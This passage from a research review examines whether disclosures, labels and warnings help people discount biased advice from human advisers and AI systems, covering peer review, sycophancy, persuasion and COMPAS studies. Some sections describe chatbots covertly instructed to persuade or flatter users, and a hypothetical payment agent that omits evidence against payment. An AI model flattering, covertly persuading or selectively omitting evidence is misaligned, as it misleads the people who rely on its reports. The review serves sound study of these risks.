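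In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued that to correct a biased judgment, people must notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust their judgment by that amount. A disclosure helps people notice the bias and perhaps makes them want to correct it. Some disclosures also give its direction, but hardly any give its size, and none can guarantee that people are able to make the adjustment.

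People's corrections for a bias vary widely, as we should expect if they have to guess its size. Wilson and Brekke, quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), reviewed earlier experiments that had warned people about an influence on their judgment. In some the bias disappeared, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who have just been thinking about kindness tend to rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise that something arbitrary prompted those thoughts, they often overcorrect and rate the stranger as less kind than they otherwise would have.

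People may pay little attention to the size of a bias even when they are told something about it. In one of the medical scenarios in *Insinuation Anxiety*, the doctor said that the patient's joining a trial would be either "helpful" or "tremendously helpful" for the doctor's career. Trust fell by about the same amount in both cases. The two conflicts differed only slightly, since other people who heard both recordings rated the larger one 5.8 out of 7 and the smaller one 5.4. Still, the result is consistent with people noticing only whether a conflict exists.

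People who are told about an adviser's conflict of interest may also look for the wrong kind of bias. Cain and Banker argue that people tend to imagine such an adviser as a liar who knows the right answer and hides it. Most doctors with a conflict of interest probably believe their own recommendations but weigh uncertain evidence in a biased way. A patient who decides that their doctor isn't lying may therefore see no need to correct for bias. On this view, disclosure worked well in some laboratory studies because the set-up made deliberate lying easy to spot.

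### When disclosure raises trust

So far disclosure has at least made people more suspicious, but it can make them less suspicious if it makes the adviser sound knowledgeable. Sah describes a study of more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men they had early prostate cancer. Surgery and radiation have similar five-year results for this condition. Some surgeons volunteered that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71% of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26% of the patients whose surgeons had not disclosed a bias.

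The two groups of patients had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery beforehand, but surgeons who volunteer a bias may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how strongly they recommend surgery. A randomised experiment is a better test of the disclosure itself. About 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon, and 74% chose surgery if the surgeon admitted a bias, compared with 65% if he did not. Those who heard the admission also trusted the surgeon's expertise more. However, their script included the line "Remember, I'm a surgeon so I know more about surgery than radiation," so the men may have been responding to that claim of expertise rather than to the admission.

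Sah's experiments with a lifestyle blog avoid this problem. Young adults read a post that praised a flat-hunting website, and some saw a line in large bold type disclosing that the website had paid the blogger to review it. The line contained no claim of expertise, yet readers who saw it thought the blogger more expert and were more inclined to take the advice. Fewer than half could recall the disclosure afterwards. Having readers write down their thoughts about the disclosure made the post less persuasive, but often still at least as persuasive as the version without one. People who skim a disclosure may therefore take it as a general sign of professionalism.

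A disclosure might also raise trust by making the adviser look honest. The University of St Andrews' *Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists this among the unintended consequences for its staff to consider. The effect probably depends on the setting, since choosers in the first lottery experiment rated advisers who had disclosed as no more honest than those who had not.

### Reviewers at a medical journal

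Most of these people were making a one-off choice in an unfamiliar situation. A professional who evaluates other people's work every week might use a disclosure better. Reviewers at a scientific journal are the closest match to the finance officer, because they read a case someone else prepared and help decide whether it is approved.

*Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that covered 1,480 manuscripts and 838 reviewers over more than three and a half years. For each manuscript, the journal's software sent some reviewers a separate email with the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations, within a day of sending the manuscript. The other reviewers got nothing extra, so the trial could compare informed and uninformed reviews of the same manuscript. The journal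 hides authors' names from reviewers, so the reviewers had no relationship to protect and little reason to feel either of the social pressures.

Reviewers scored each manuscript from 1 to 5 on how desirable it was to publish. The average was 2.70 when reviewers did not see the declarations and 2.74 when they did. Manuscripts whose authors had declared a conflict also scored slightly higher when reviewers knew about it, averaging 2.96 rather than 2.85, though chance could explain the difference. The journal's editors had previously said that it would take a difference of about 0.4 points to change their decision. The trial was large enough for its results to make a drop of even 0.1 points unlikely.

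Inattention was not the main reason, since 78% of the informed reviewers remembered seeing the declarations when surveyed later. Reviewers also strongly believed that they could correct for a conflict if they knew about it. Yet when John and colleagues asked them what score they would have given with the opposite information, their answers were almost identical to their real scores. Of the 221 informed reviewers who answered a question about their written comments, 81% said that the declaration had not affected those comments at all.

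The reviewers may have been right not to change their scores. A declared conflict does not mean that a manuscript is flawed, and many of the declarations were fairly innocuous, such as a government or university grant. Only 115 of the 525 conflicted manuscripts reported commercial funding, and reviewers did not mark those down either. Nobody established which manuscripts were biased, so the trial measured whether reviewers changed their scores, not whether they judged well. Disclosure left both the average and the spread of scores much the same, and most reviewers said they had not used the information. This suggests that they did not mark flawed manuscripts down and sound ones up, which could have improved their judgments without changing the average.

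John and colleagues think that reviewers did not know what to do with the disclosures. A reviewer who learns that an author has received consulting fees still doesn't know whether to reject the manuscript, examine its methods more closely or ask for another opinion, and journals offer no agreed guidance. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the reviewers had noticed a possible bias and seemed to care about it, but they had no estimate of its size.

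A Cleveland Clinic trial that removed much of the social pressure also found little effect. According to Sah, the hospital wrote to patients before their appointments if their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. The study included just over 1,900 patients, and 57% of those surveyed after receiving the letter were aware of the conflict. The letter did not significantly change patients' trust in their doctor or how many missed or cancelled appointments. Patients cannot easily find another doctor, which gives them a reason to keep trusting the one they have. The journal's reviewers had no such reason, but they did not respond to the disclosure either.

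### What carries over to an AI

The panhandler effect will probably be weaker when the adviser is an AI. A payment agent isn't in the room waiting for the finance officer's answer, and it won't lose a bonus if the officer refuses. An agent that writes in a friendly, personal style might still make some officers feel awkward about refusing, but we can't estimate how many from experiments with human advisers.

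The officer may feel more pressure from the people behind the agent. For example, a purchasing manager may have set it up and promised the supplier payment by Friday. If a notice states that the agent works for the purchasing team, which has a target for fast payment, the officer will know exactly who would lose out from a refusal. If the manager can also see who refused, the situation starts to resemble the lottery experiments, where the chooser knew what the adviser wanted and had to disappoint them openly. The officer's relationship with the manager will also last much longer than a conversation with a stranger beside a truck.

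An officer may be less afraid of insulting somebody when refusing an AI agent's recommendation, because the officer can blame the agent for a bad recommendation without accusing a colleague of anything. A notice that the agent may be wrong could make refusing even easier by giving the officer a polite reason. Disclosure by a human adviser doesn't offer this possible benefit, since "I think you're biased" is much harder to say to a person. But if the officer's own boss chose the agent and is proud of it, frequent refusals could look like criticism of the boss.

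Even without social pressure, we shouldn't expect officers to discount correctly. The journal's reviewers faced almost none, and disclosure still didn't change their scores. Anchoring doesn't require a human adviser either, as the phone numbers show. If the officer learns that a third of the $48,000 delivery never arrived and wants to make a partial payment, a fair amount might be $32,000. But the officer will be working down from the agent's $48,000 and may stop at too high a figure. The evidence is less direct for a choice between approving and refusing, because participants in most of the anchoring experiments had to give a number.

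A notice such as "This agent specialises in supplier payments and tends to favour releasing them" could also signal expertise, much as the surgeon's disclosure did. A shorter notice might avoid that, but an officer who sees it above every request will probably stop thinking about it, and the blog readers found the post more persuasive when they gave the disclosure little thought.

Like the reviewers, the officer doesn't know how large the bias is, but the company can estimate it. Measuring how far a particular doctor leans towards a particular drug would be very hard. A company can run its agent on several hundred old invoices whose outcomes it already knows, and count how often the agent recommends paying a bad one or leaves out a document that counts against payment. The officer would then know how often this happens on average, but not whether the agent had left anything out this time.

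Cain and Banker's point about honest bias may matter most for what the officer does next. An officer who takes a disclosure of bias to mean that the agent might lie will check the summary against the three attached documents. Every sentence in the summary may well be accurate, and the check could leave the officer more confident in the payment without having looked for the missing email.

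## Labelling AI text and warning its readers

Researchers have also tested disclosure when the adviser is an AI. In most of these experiments, people read a message from a language model or talk to one, then give their opinion on a public policy or a personal matter. Telling them only that an AI is involved makes little difference to how far their views move. Telling them that the AI may flatter them lowers their opinion of it, but the AI still seems to influence them about as much. Some warnings weaken an AI's influence, mainly warnings that it may be trying to persuade people or that it is biased against their side. But in at least one experiment, such a warning also made people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs.

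### Labels that name only the source

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a source label on 1,601 Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote four messages of about 100 words, each taking a position on a little-discussed policy question, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes salaries. Each participant read one message and rated their agreement with its position from 0 to 100 before and after reading. Some were told that the information was "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", some that it came from a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

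Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the label made no significant difference. The AI-label group also rated the message about as accurate as the other groups did.

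The word "expert" makes this a slightly odd test, since it could have offset any distrust of AI. But a plainer label did no better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points after people talked to an unlabelled chatbot, and by 13.1 points when the chatbot was identified as an AI and carried the European Union's label for AI-generated content. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and 97.8% of people remembered the label afterwards. The label didn't make the chatbot seem noticeably more manipulative either.

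One likely reason is that people who use a chatbot already know it is an AI. A finance officer who deals with a payment agent every day already knows this about the agent too.

An AI label is more informative to people who thought a person was advising them, but it may also make the advice more persuasive to them. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which an AI argued against participants' views on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. People in pilot studies had described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, so participants may have seen little point in trying to change its mind. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They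 Change Your Mind?* reports that participants in research by Tormala and Lu were also more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. If the finance officer had assumed that the purchasing manager wrote the payment summary, learning that an agent wrote it might make the officer less inclined to dispute it.

These experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether a label helps them tell good information from bad. Lin and Zhang (*Visible sources and invisible risks*) tested that more directly with 433 people in China. Each participant read eight short health posts written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly added a red label to some posts that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's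 credibility from 1 to 5.

The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points and raised the credibility of false ones. Since people generally found the accurate posts more believable to begin with, the label narrowed the gap in credibility, which means people distinguished less between accurate and false posts.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see AI as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which counts against careful explanations. They did not test this account. A simpler possibility is that a label could make readers less sure of their own impressions, so they score every post closer to the middle. The choice of posts may also have contributed. The researchers picked false posts that had scored between 1.5 and 2.5 in a trial run, which left more room for their ratings to rise than to fall.

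Lin and Zhang acknowledge that most earlier studies in health and news found that AI labels lowered ratings of all content. Eight posts are too few to conclude that labels generally help falsehoods. But neither pattern would help an approver. If a label lowers the credibility of everything equally, it makes the approver more skeptical overall but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

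### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

A stronger measure is to tell people that the AI may be biased. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral researcher at Cornell University, and colleagues tried this with autocomplete, which influences people less visibly than an argument does. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested issues.

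*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. While some of them typed, an AI suggested phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group.

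The second experiment tested the warnings on 1,097 people, whose opinions the researchers had measured weeks earlier. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some received a warning before they started and others a debriefing right after they finished. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions.

Accounts of the warning differ. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described a stronger warning in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. He said the team told people the AI was going to be biased, or had been, "and nothing helped". Neither account mentions telling people which side the suggestions favoured, so the result may not apply to warnings that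 specify the direction of the bias.

The bias would have been hard to spot without being told which side the suggestions favored. Science News quoted one suggestion, which said the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. That is an ordinary argument, and it is evidence of bias only when every other suggestion supports the same side. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

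Williams-Ceci offers possible explanations for the shift. People may bring their opinions into line with what they have just written, or work out what they think by looking at it. Or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. This last explanation best fits the people who accepted no suggestions, although the others could also apply if those people wrote more one-sided essays in their own words. In each case, people come to hold the AI's arguments partly as their own, which makes the arguments hard to discount as advice from a biased source.

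A debriefing might still work if it dealt with the arguments themselves. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AIs argued for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief in the theories rose substantially, but later corrections reversed the effect. A correction tells people what is wrong with a claim, which a general notice of bias doesn't do. The comparison is imperfect because arguments about the death penalty, unlike false claims about a conspiracy, usually can't be refuted.

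### Warnings about flattery

Williams-Ceci also wondered whether a warning has to be visible while the AI is exerting its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a warning that was visible during that time. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute from their own life, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

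Participants sent eight messages to a chatbot. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and the remaining participants saw none. The first group's banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second group's banner stated that the chatbot was an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third group saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

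Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how far they thought they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make amends or change. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each group differed from the group without a banner. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small difference.

| Measure | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
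|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | less than 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

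Both flattery warnings significantly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and their interest in using it again. Neither significantly changed their belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

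The evidence for that gap is stronger for willingness to repair the conflict than for people's belief in their own rightness. The fuller warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and belief in one's own rightness by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are so close that the warning may well have affected both about equally. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would be too small to matter. The data are compatible with a reduction in rightness of up to 0.20, so a useful effect remains possible. For willingness to repair the conflict, they are compatible with an improvement of at most 0.09 with the fuller warning, which is below that threshold.

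The effects on trust were also small. The warnings may have done very little, and the questions about the chatbot may have been slightly better at detecting what they did. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how much influence a warning could have removed. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that such chatbots make people less willing to repair a conflict.

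### Why influence can survive distrust

Other experiments also suggest that people can distrust an adviser or detect its bias and still be swayed. In the lottery experiments with human advisers, disclosure lowered trust but made people more likely to follow bad advice. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that participants who correctly detected an AI's political bias were not significantly less influenced by it. It also found some evidence that people who already knew more about AI were less influenced, which may mean that general knowledge helps more than detecting a particular bias. But people who know about AI differ from others in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that the knowledge itself helps.

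Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. The first is that a warning changes people's considered opinion of the AI, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The results fit this quite well, because neither flattery warning reduced how understood, validated and cared for participants felt. But it can't be a general explanation, because neither a 100-word message about college athletes nor autocomplete makes people feel understood.

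The researchers also suggest that people think such a warning applies to others but not to themselves. The autocomplete experiments offer some support, since most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. If this is right, a warning should work better when it explains why its particular reader is at risk. For example, an officer who handles deliveries might be more likely to act on "This agent tends to omit delivery complaints" than on "AI can be biased".

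The remaining suggestion is that a warning makes people feel they understand the system, and so rely on it more. If that were the main effect, warned participants should have been more influenced than the others, but they weren't. A rise in confidence could still have cancelled out some benefit from the warning.

Gallegos and colleagues touch on a simpler explanation for written arguments. Their messages relied on statistics and expert quotations, which can be credible whoever presents them, so a reader can reasonably distrust the writer and still be persuaded. For example, one message stated that college sports had brought in $18.9 billion in 2019. A reader who learns that an AI wrote this sentence might check the figure, but has little reason to think that the colleges earned less.

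Readers should discount true facts when they know that someone selected them to support one side. None of the source labels disclosed this. Even the flattery warning covered only how the chatbot might respond to the user, not that it might leave out the other person's side of the dispute. Readers would also have struggled to meet Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias, since none of the labels or warnings gave the bias's size. If this explanation is right, a warning about selective or persuasive intent should work better, and there is now some evidence that it does.

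### Warnings that reduced persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence for warnings. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with an AI instructed to change their views. Some first received a brief warning that such systems can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 48%, and the true reduction probably lies between 37% and 59%.

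The warning did not significantly reduce readers' trust in generative AI in general. This is almost the reverse of the result for flattery, where trust fell and influence hardly changed. The two measures of trust differ, since people can become wary of one conversation without thinking less of the technology. Even so, a survey about trust would have been a poor way to tell which of these warnings worked.

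*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion, although identifying it as an AI had not. A third experiment, in DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), compared a general warning with a directional one. It recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried, over three rounds, to talk each of them out of it.

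Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The rest read a directional warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, so its answers might too. Half of this group also read facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

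Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general warning made almost no difference. The directional warning reduced the fall to 0.93 points (23% less persuasion), and the added material about Altman reduced it to 0.86 (28% less). People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued back more, so they weren't just ignoring the AI.

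Participants were randomly assigned to the messages and did the same task, so the content of the warning must have made the difference. But besides naming a direction, the directional warnings were longer than the general one and appealed to party loyalty, a powerful motive. They also worked whether or not the mistaken belief was typical of the participant's own party. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then resist its case against rent control, even though that isn't a left-wing argument. This suggests that many people were reacting to a hostile source without checking whether the argument leaned the way the warning described. A warning that a payment agent favours approval might prompt much less resistance, because the agent isn't a political opponent.

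The resistance also didn't make people's beliefs more accurate. ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and argue for the economists' consensus. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants abandoned their mistaken belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. If the economists are right, the warning kept some people from correcting a mistake. Orchinik and Rand likewise measured how far beliefs moved, so their study shows that their warning made people harder to persuade, but not that it made them better at deciding when to be persuaded.

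The warnings in these experiments may have worked partly because the AI was openly arguing with people, who could resist by defending what they already thought. A flattering chatbot takes the user's side, so there is no opposing argument to resist, and an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of the user's own essay. The finance officer usually has no opinion about an invoice before reading the agent's summary, so a warning could make them suspicious of the summary, but they would have no earlier view to defend.

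### Covert and open persuasion

A large field experiment suggests that noticing persuasion is not enough to resist it, though the experiment was not designed to test disclosure. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 registered voters use a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. For some voters, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

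Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points of support. People in the open conversation changed their minds even though they noticed the persuasion. They rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them, and 1.28 higher for bias, than people who had chatted about autumn did.

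The two groups' experiences differed in much more than openness, so we can't conclude that openness makes an AI more persuasive or that hidden influence is harmless. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. When it did come up, the sentences about it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The open conversation was also entirely about basic income, and the researchers asked for people's opinions as soon as it ended.

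Exposure alone doesn't account for the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert persuasion moved the people it reached by 0.068 standard deviations, far less than the open conversation did. The estimate was 0.14 for people who had a chance to discuss basic income in the day before the survey. This suggests that timing matters, although these people may have differed from the rest.

A hidden slant also seems to work much better when the conversation is about the matter in question. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present it favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later. The topic was different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A payment summary is entirely about the payment,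 and the officer reads it just before deciding, so it could have more influence than the covert chatbot did, even if nobody notices a slant.

To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would have to keep the conversation the same and change only what people know about it. Orchinik and Rand came close by adding a warning to an otherwise similar conversation, and persuasion fell by about half. Both results can be true, because a warning can remove much of an AI's influence and still leave a good deal of it.

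### Opinions and approvals

Almost all of these experiments asked for opinions on questions with no agreed right answer. If a warning halves the effect of an argument about basic income, nobody can say whether the warned person now has a better opinion. The experiments on health posts and economic beliefs are partial exceptions, and in both, disclosure made people's beliefs less accurate on average. This suggests that reducing persuasion doesn't always protect judgment. But the AI in the economics experiment was arguing for the expert view, so a warning could hardly have made beliefs more accurate. Warnings have done better where the AI's advice is sometimes wrong and the researchers know the right answer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that warnings reduced people's use of wrong AI advice in two of three experiments.

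The participants were also mostly online volunteers who lost nothing by being persuaded. An officer who must explain a missing $48,000 has a stronger reason to act on a warning. But the officer sees the same warning many times a day, which should weaken its effect, while most participants saw theirs once. We can't tell from opinion experiments which difference matters more.

Finally, participants who became suspicious could usually do little more than argue back or keep an earlier opinion, but the officer can open the other thirty-seven documents. A warning that prompted the officer to open them could be more useful than any warning in these experiments.

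## Warning people who decide on a machine's recommendation

When the outcome of a decision is known, researchers can test whether a warning made people more accurate, which is seldom possible in experiments on opinions. For example, they can ask people which past defendants were likely to reoffend and check the answers against later records. In most of these experiments, general warnings have not made people more accurate, and some have led people to reject good advice. Warnings about a particular case or claim could work better, but the results so far are mixed.

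### The Wisconsin warnings

In *State v. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his scores from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The judge had ruled out probation partly because the scores and Loomis's record suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate.

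The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the scores, with conditions. According to the opinion, which FindLaw publishes in full, judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They also may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, and they must explain which other factors support the sentence. Any report to the judge that contains a score must list these limits in writing and give five cautions:

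- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs its factors or calculates its scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it.
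- Northpointe did not develop COMPAS for sentencing, but for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score. Most of them are fallibility warnings. The caution about minority offenders comes close to a directional warning, but a judge who reads it still doesn't know whether or how much to adjust a score. None of the cautions gives an error rate for the scores.

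The court cited no test of whether such warnings change what judges do. EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* quoted the law professor Danielle Citron's objection that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction". If Citron is right, a judge could believe all five cautions and still follow the score.

Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately about how judges should use the scores. One stressed that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not rely on it. It is hard for anyone, including the judge, to tell whether a score was only considered or also relied on. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may have been right, but people often underestimate how much a recommendation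 has influenced them.

The other justice wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's relevance to the case and its strengths and weaknesses. That would have required judges to use the warnings as well as read them. It would also have been difficult, since the same justice complained that the Supreme Court itself did not understand COMPAS and had got few answers when it asked the lawyers how the tool worked.

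### Tests of the court's warnings

An early experiment tested one of the cautions on 225 online workers. They read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. A third of the workers saw only the profiles and were right 54.2% of the time. Accuracy was 51.0% among those who also saw COMPAS scores without the caution, and 53.5% among those who saw the scores with the caution about minority offenders. None of these differences was statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right about 65% of the time, so the workers would have been more accurate if they had followed its scores.

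The scores did affect the workers' judgments. In a follow-up, the researchers raised every score by three points for some people and lowered it by three for others. People who saw the raised scores gave the same defendants an average risk rating of 5.96, compared with 3.88 for those who saw the lowered ones. The follow-up did not test whether a warning would have weakened this anchoring effect.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings much more thoroughly in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*. They asked 878 Americans who had served on juries to judge fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. Max Planck Law's summary of the same title describes what happened as they varied the procedure.

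| What participants received | Result |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | Estimates of risk and confidence changed, but bail decisions did not, and participants got no better at identifying who would reoffend |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| The machine's low accuracy as well as the warnings | Essentially the same |
| The warnings, without first deciding unaided | Bail decisions still did not change |
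| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent crime | No change in the results |
| Feedback and payment for correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice significantly less, but mainly where it was closer to the truth |

The warnings changed people's estimates without changing their decisions, which can happen because a decision changes only if the estimate crosses a threshold. Suppose someone would refuse bail to any defendant with at least a 50% chance of reoffending. If a warning lowers their estimate from 75% to 65%, they will still refuse bail.

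The graphical warnings led people to overrule the machine more often than the other versions did, but they made people worse at telling good advice from bad. A company that counted only overrides would have rated the graphical warnings the most successful.

These participants were not judges, who have more experience and may take a court's warning more seriously. They also decided on bail, whereas *Loomis* was about sentencing. But so many versions of the warning failed that the legal wording is unlikely to be the main problem.

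*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), an earlier study by the same researchers and a colleague, suggests what the warnings lacked. It also used fifty Broward County cases. The researchers built their own prediction tool, which was right for 68% of defendants overall. They told participants this and added that the tool was not always correct. In the fifty cases, the tool predicted that 18 defendants would reoffend, but 24 did. Three quarters of its mistakes were in failing to identify someone who reoffended.

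Participants knew how often the tool was wrong, but not that it usually erred by predicting that a defendant would stay out of trouble. Its advice shifted their own predictions slightly in the same direction. A warning about the direction of the tool's errors might have countered this, but the researchers did not test one. They found that people became more likely to follow the tool's advice only when paid to follow it, not when told the true outcome after every case or paid for correct answers.

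### Teaching people about AI

COMPAS gives a judge a number, while a language model can argue fluently for its answer, and today's models are right far more often than COMPAS. Both differences could make a short warning easier to ignore. Several researchers have therefore tried teaching people, at greater length, how these models work and where they fail.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a brief version on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent around four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, its risks and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a short general introduction. All of them then had to accept or reject ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles. Four of the solutions were wrong.

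Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% for the others, a statistically significant difference. Students without the lesson accepted correct solutions 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with about 15 points for students with it. The lesson seems to have made students more reluctant to accept any solution, without helping them spot the faulty ones.

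With 36 students, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The text also may not have taught its most important point well. Students who read it felt they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. Students who took longer to decide showed a similar tradeoff, accepting fewer wrong solutions but rejecting more correct ones.

Across both groups, students rejected 69 wrong solutions but then solved the puzzle correctly only 22 times. Approvers can often prevent harm just by refusing, but finding the right answer matters more when they have to decide what to pay instead.

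A longer lesson with practice may work better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour workshop that taught middle-school pupils to question a model's answers during a science task. The workshop changed how pupils interacted with the model, at least in the short term. According to the paper, two hours of teaching is unlikely to produce stable expertise, and pupils need practical habits as well as knowledge of how AI works, because people who can evaluate an explanation elsewhere may not think to do so when it comes from a model and sounds confident. This would explain why a text about ChatGPT's limitations had so little effect, though the pupils, tasks and lessons differed too much for a direct comparison.

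Even much longer training leaves people vulnerable to bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with errors that the researchers had inserted for three of the cases.

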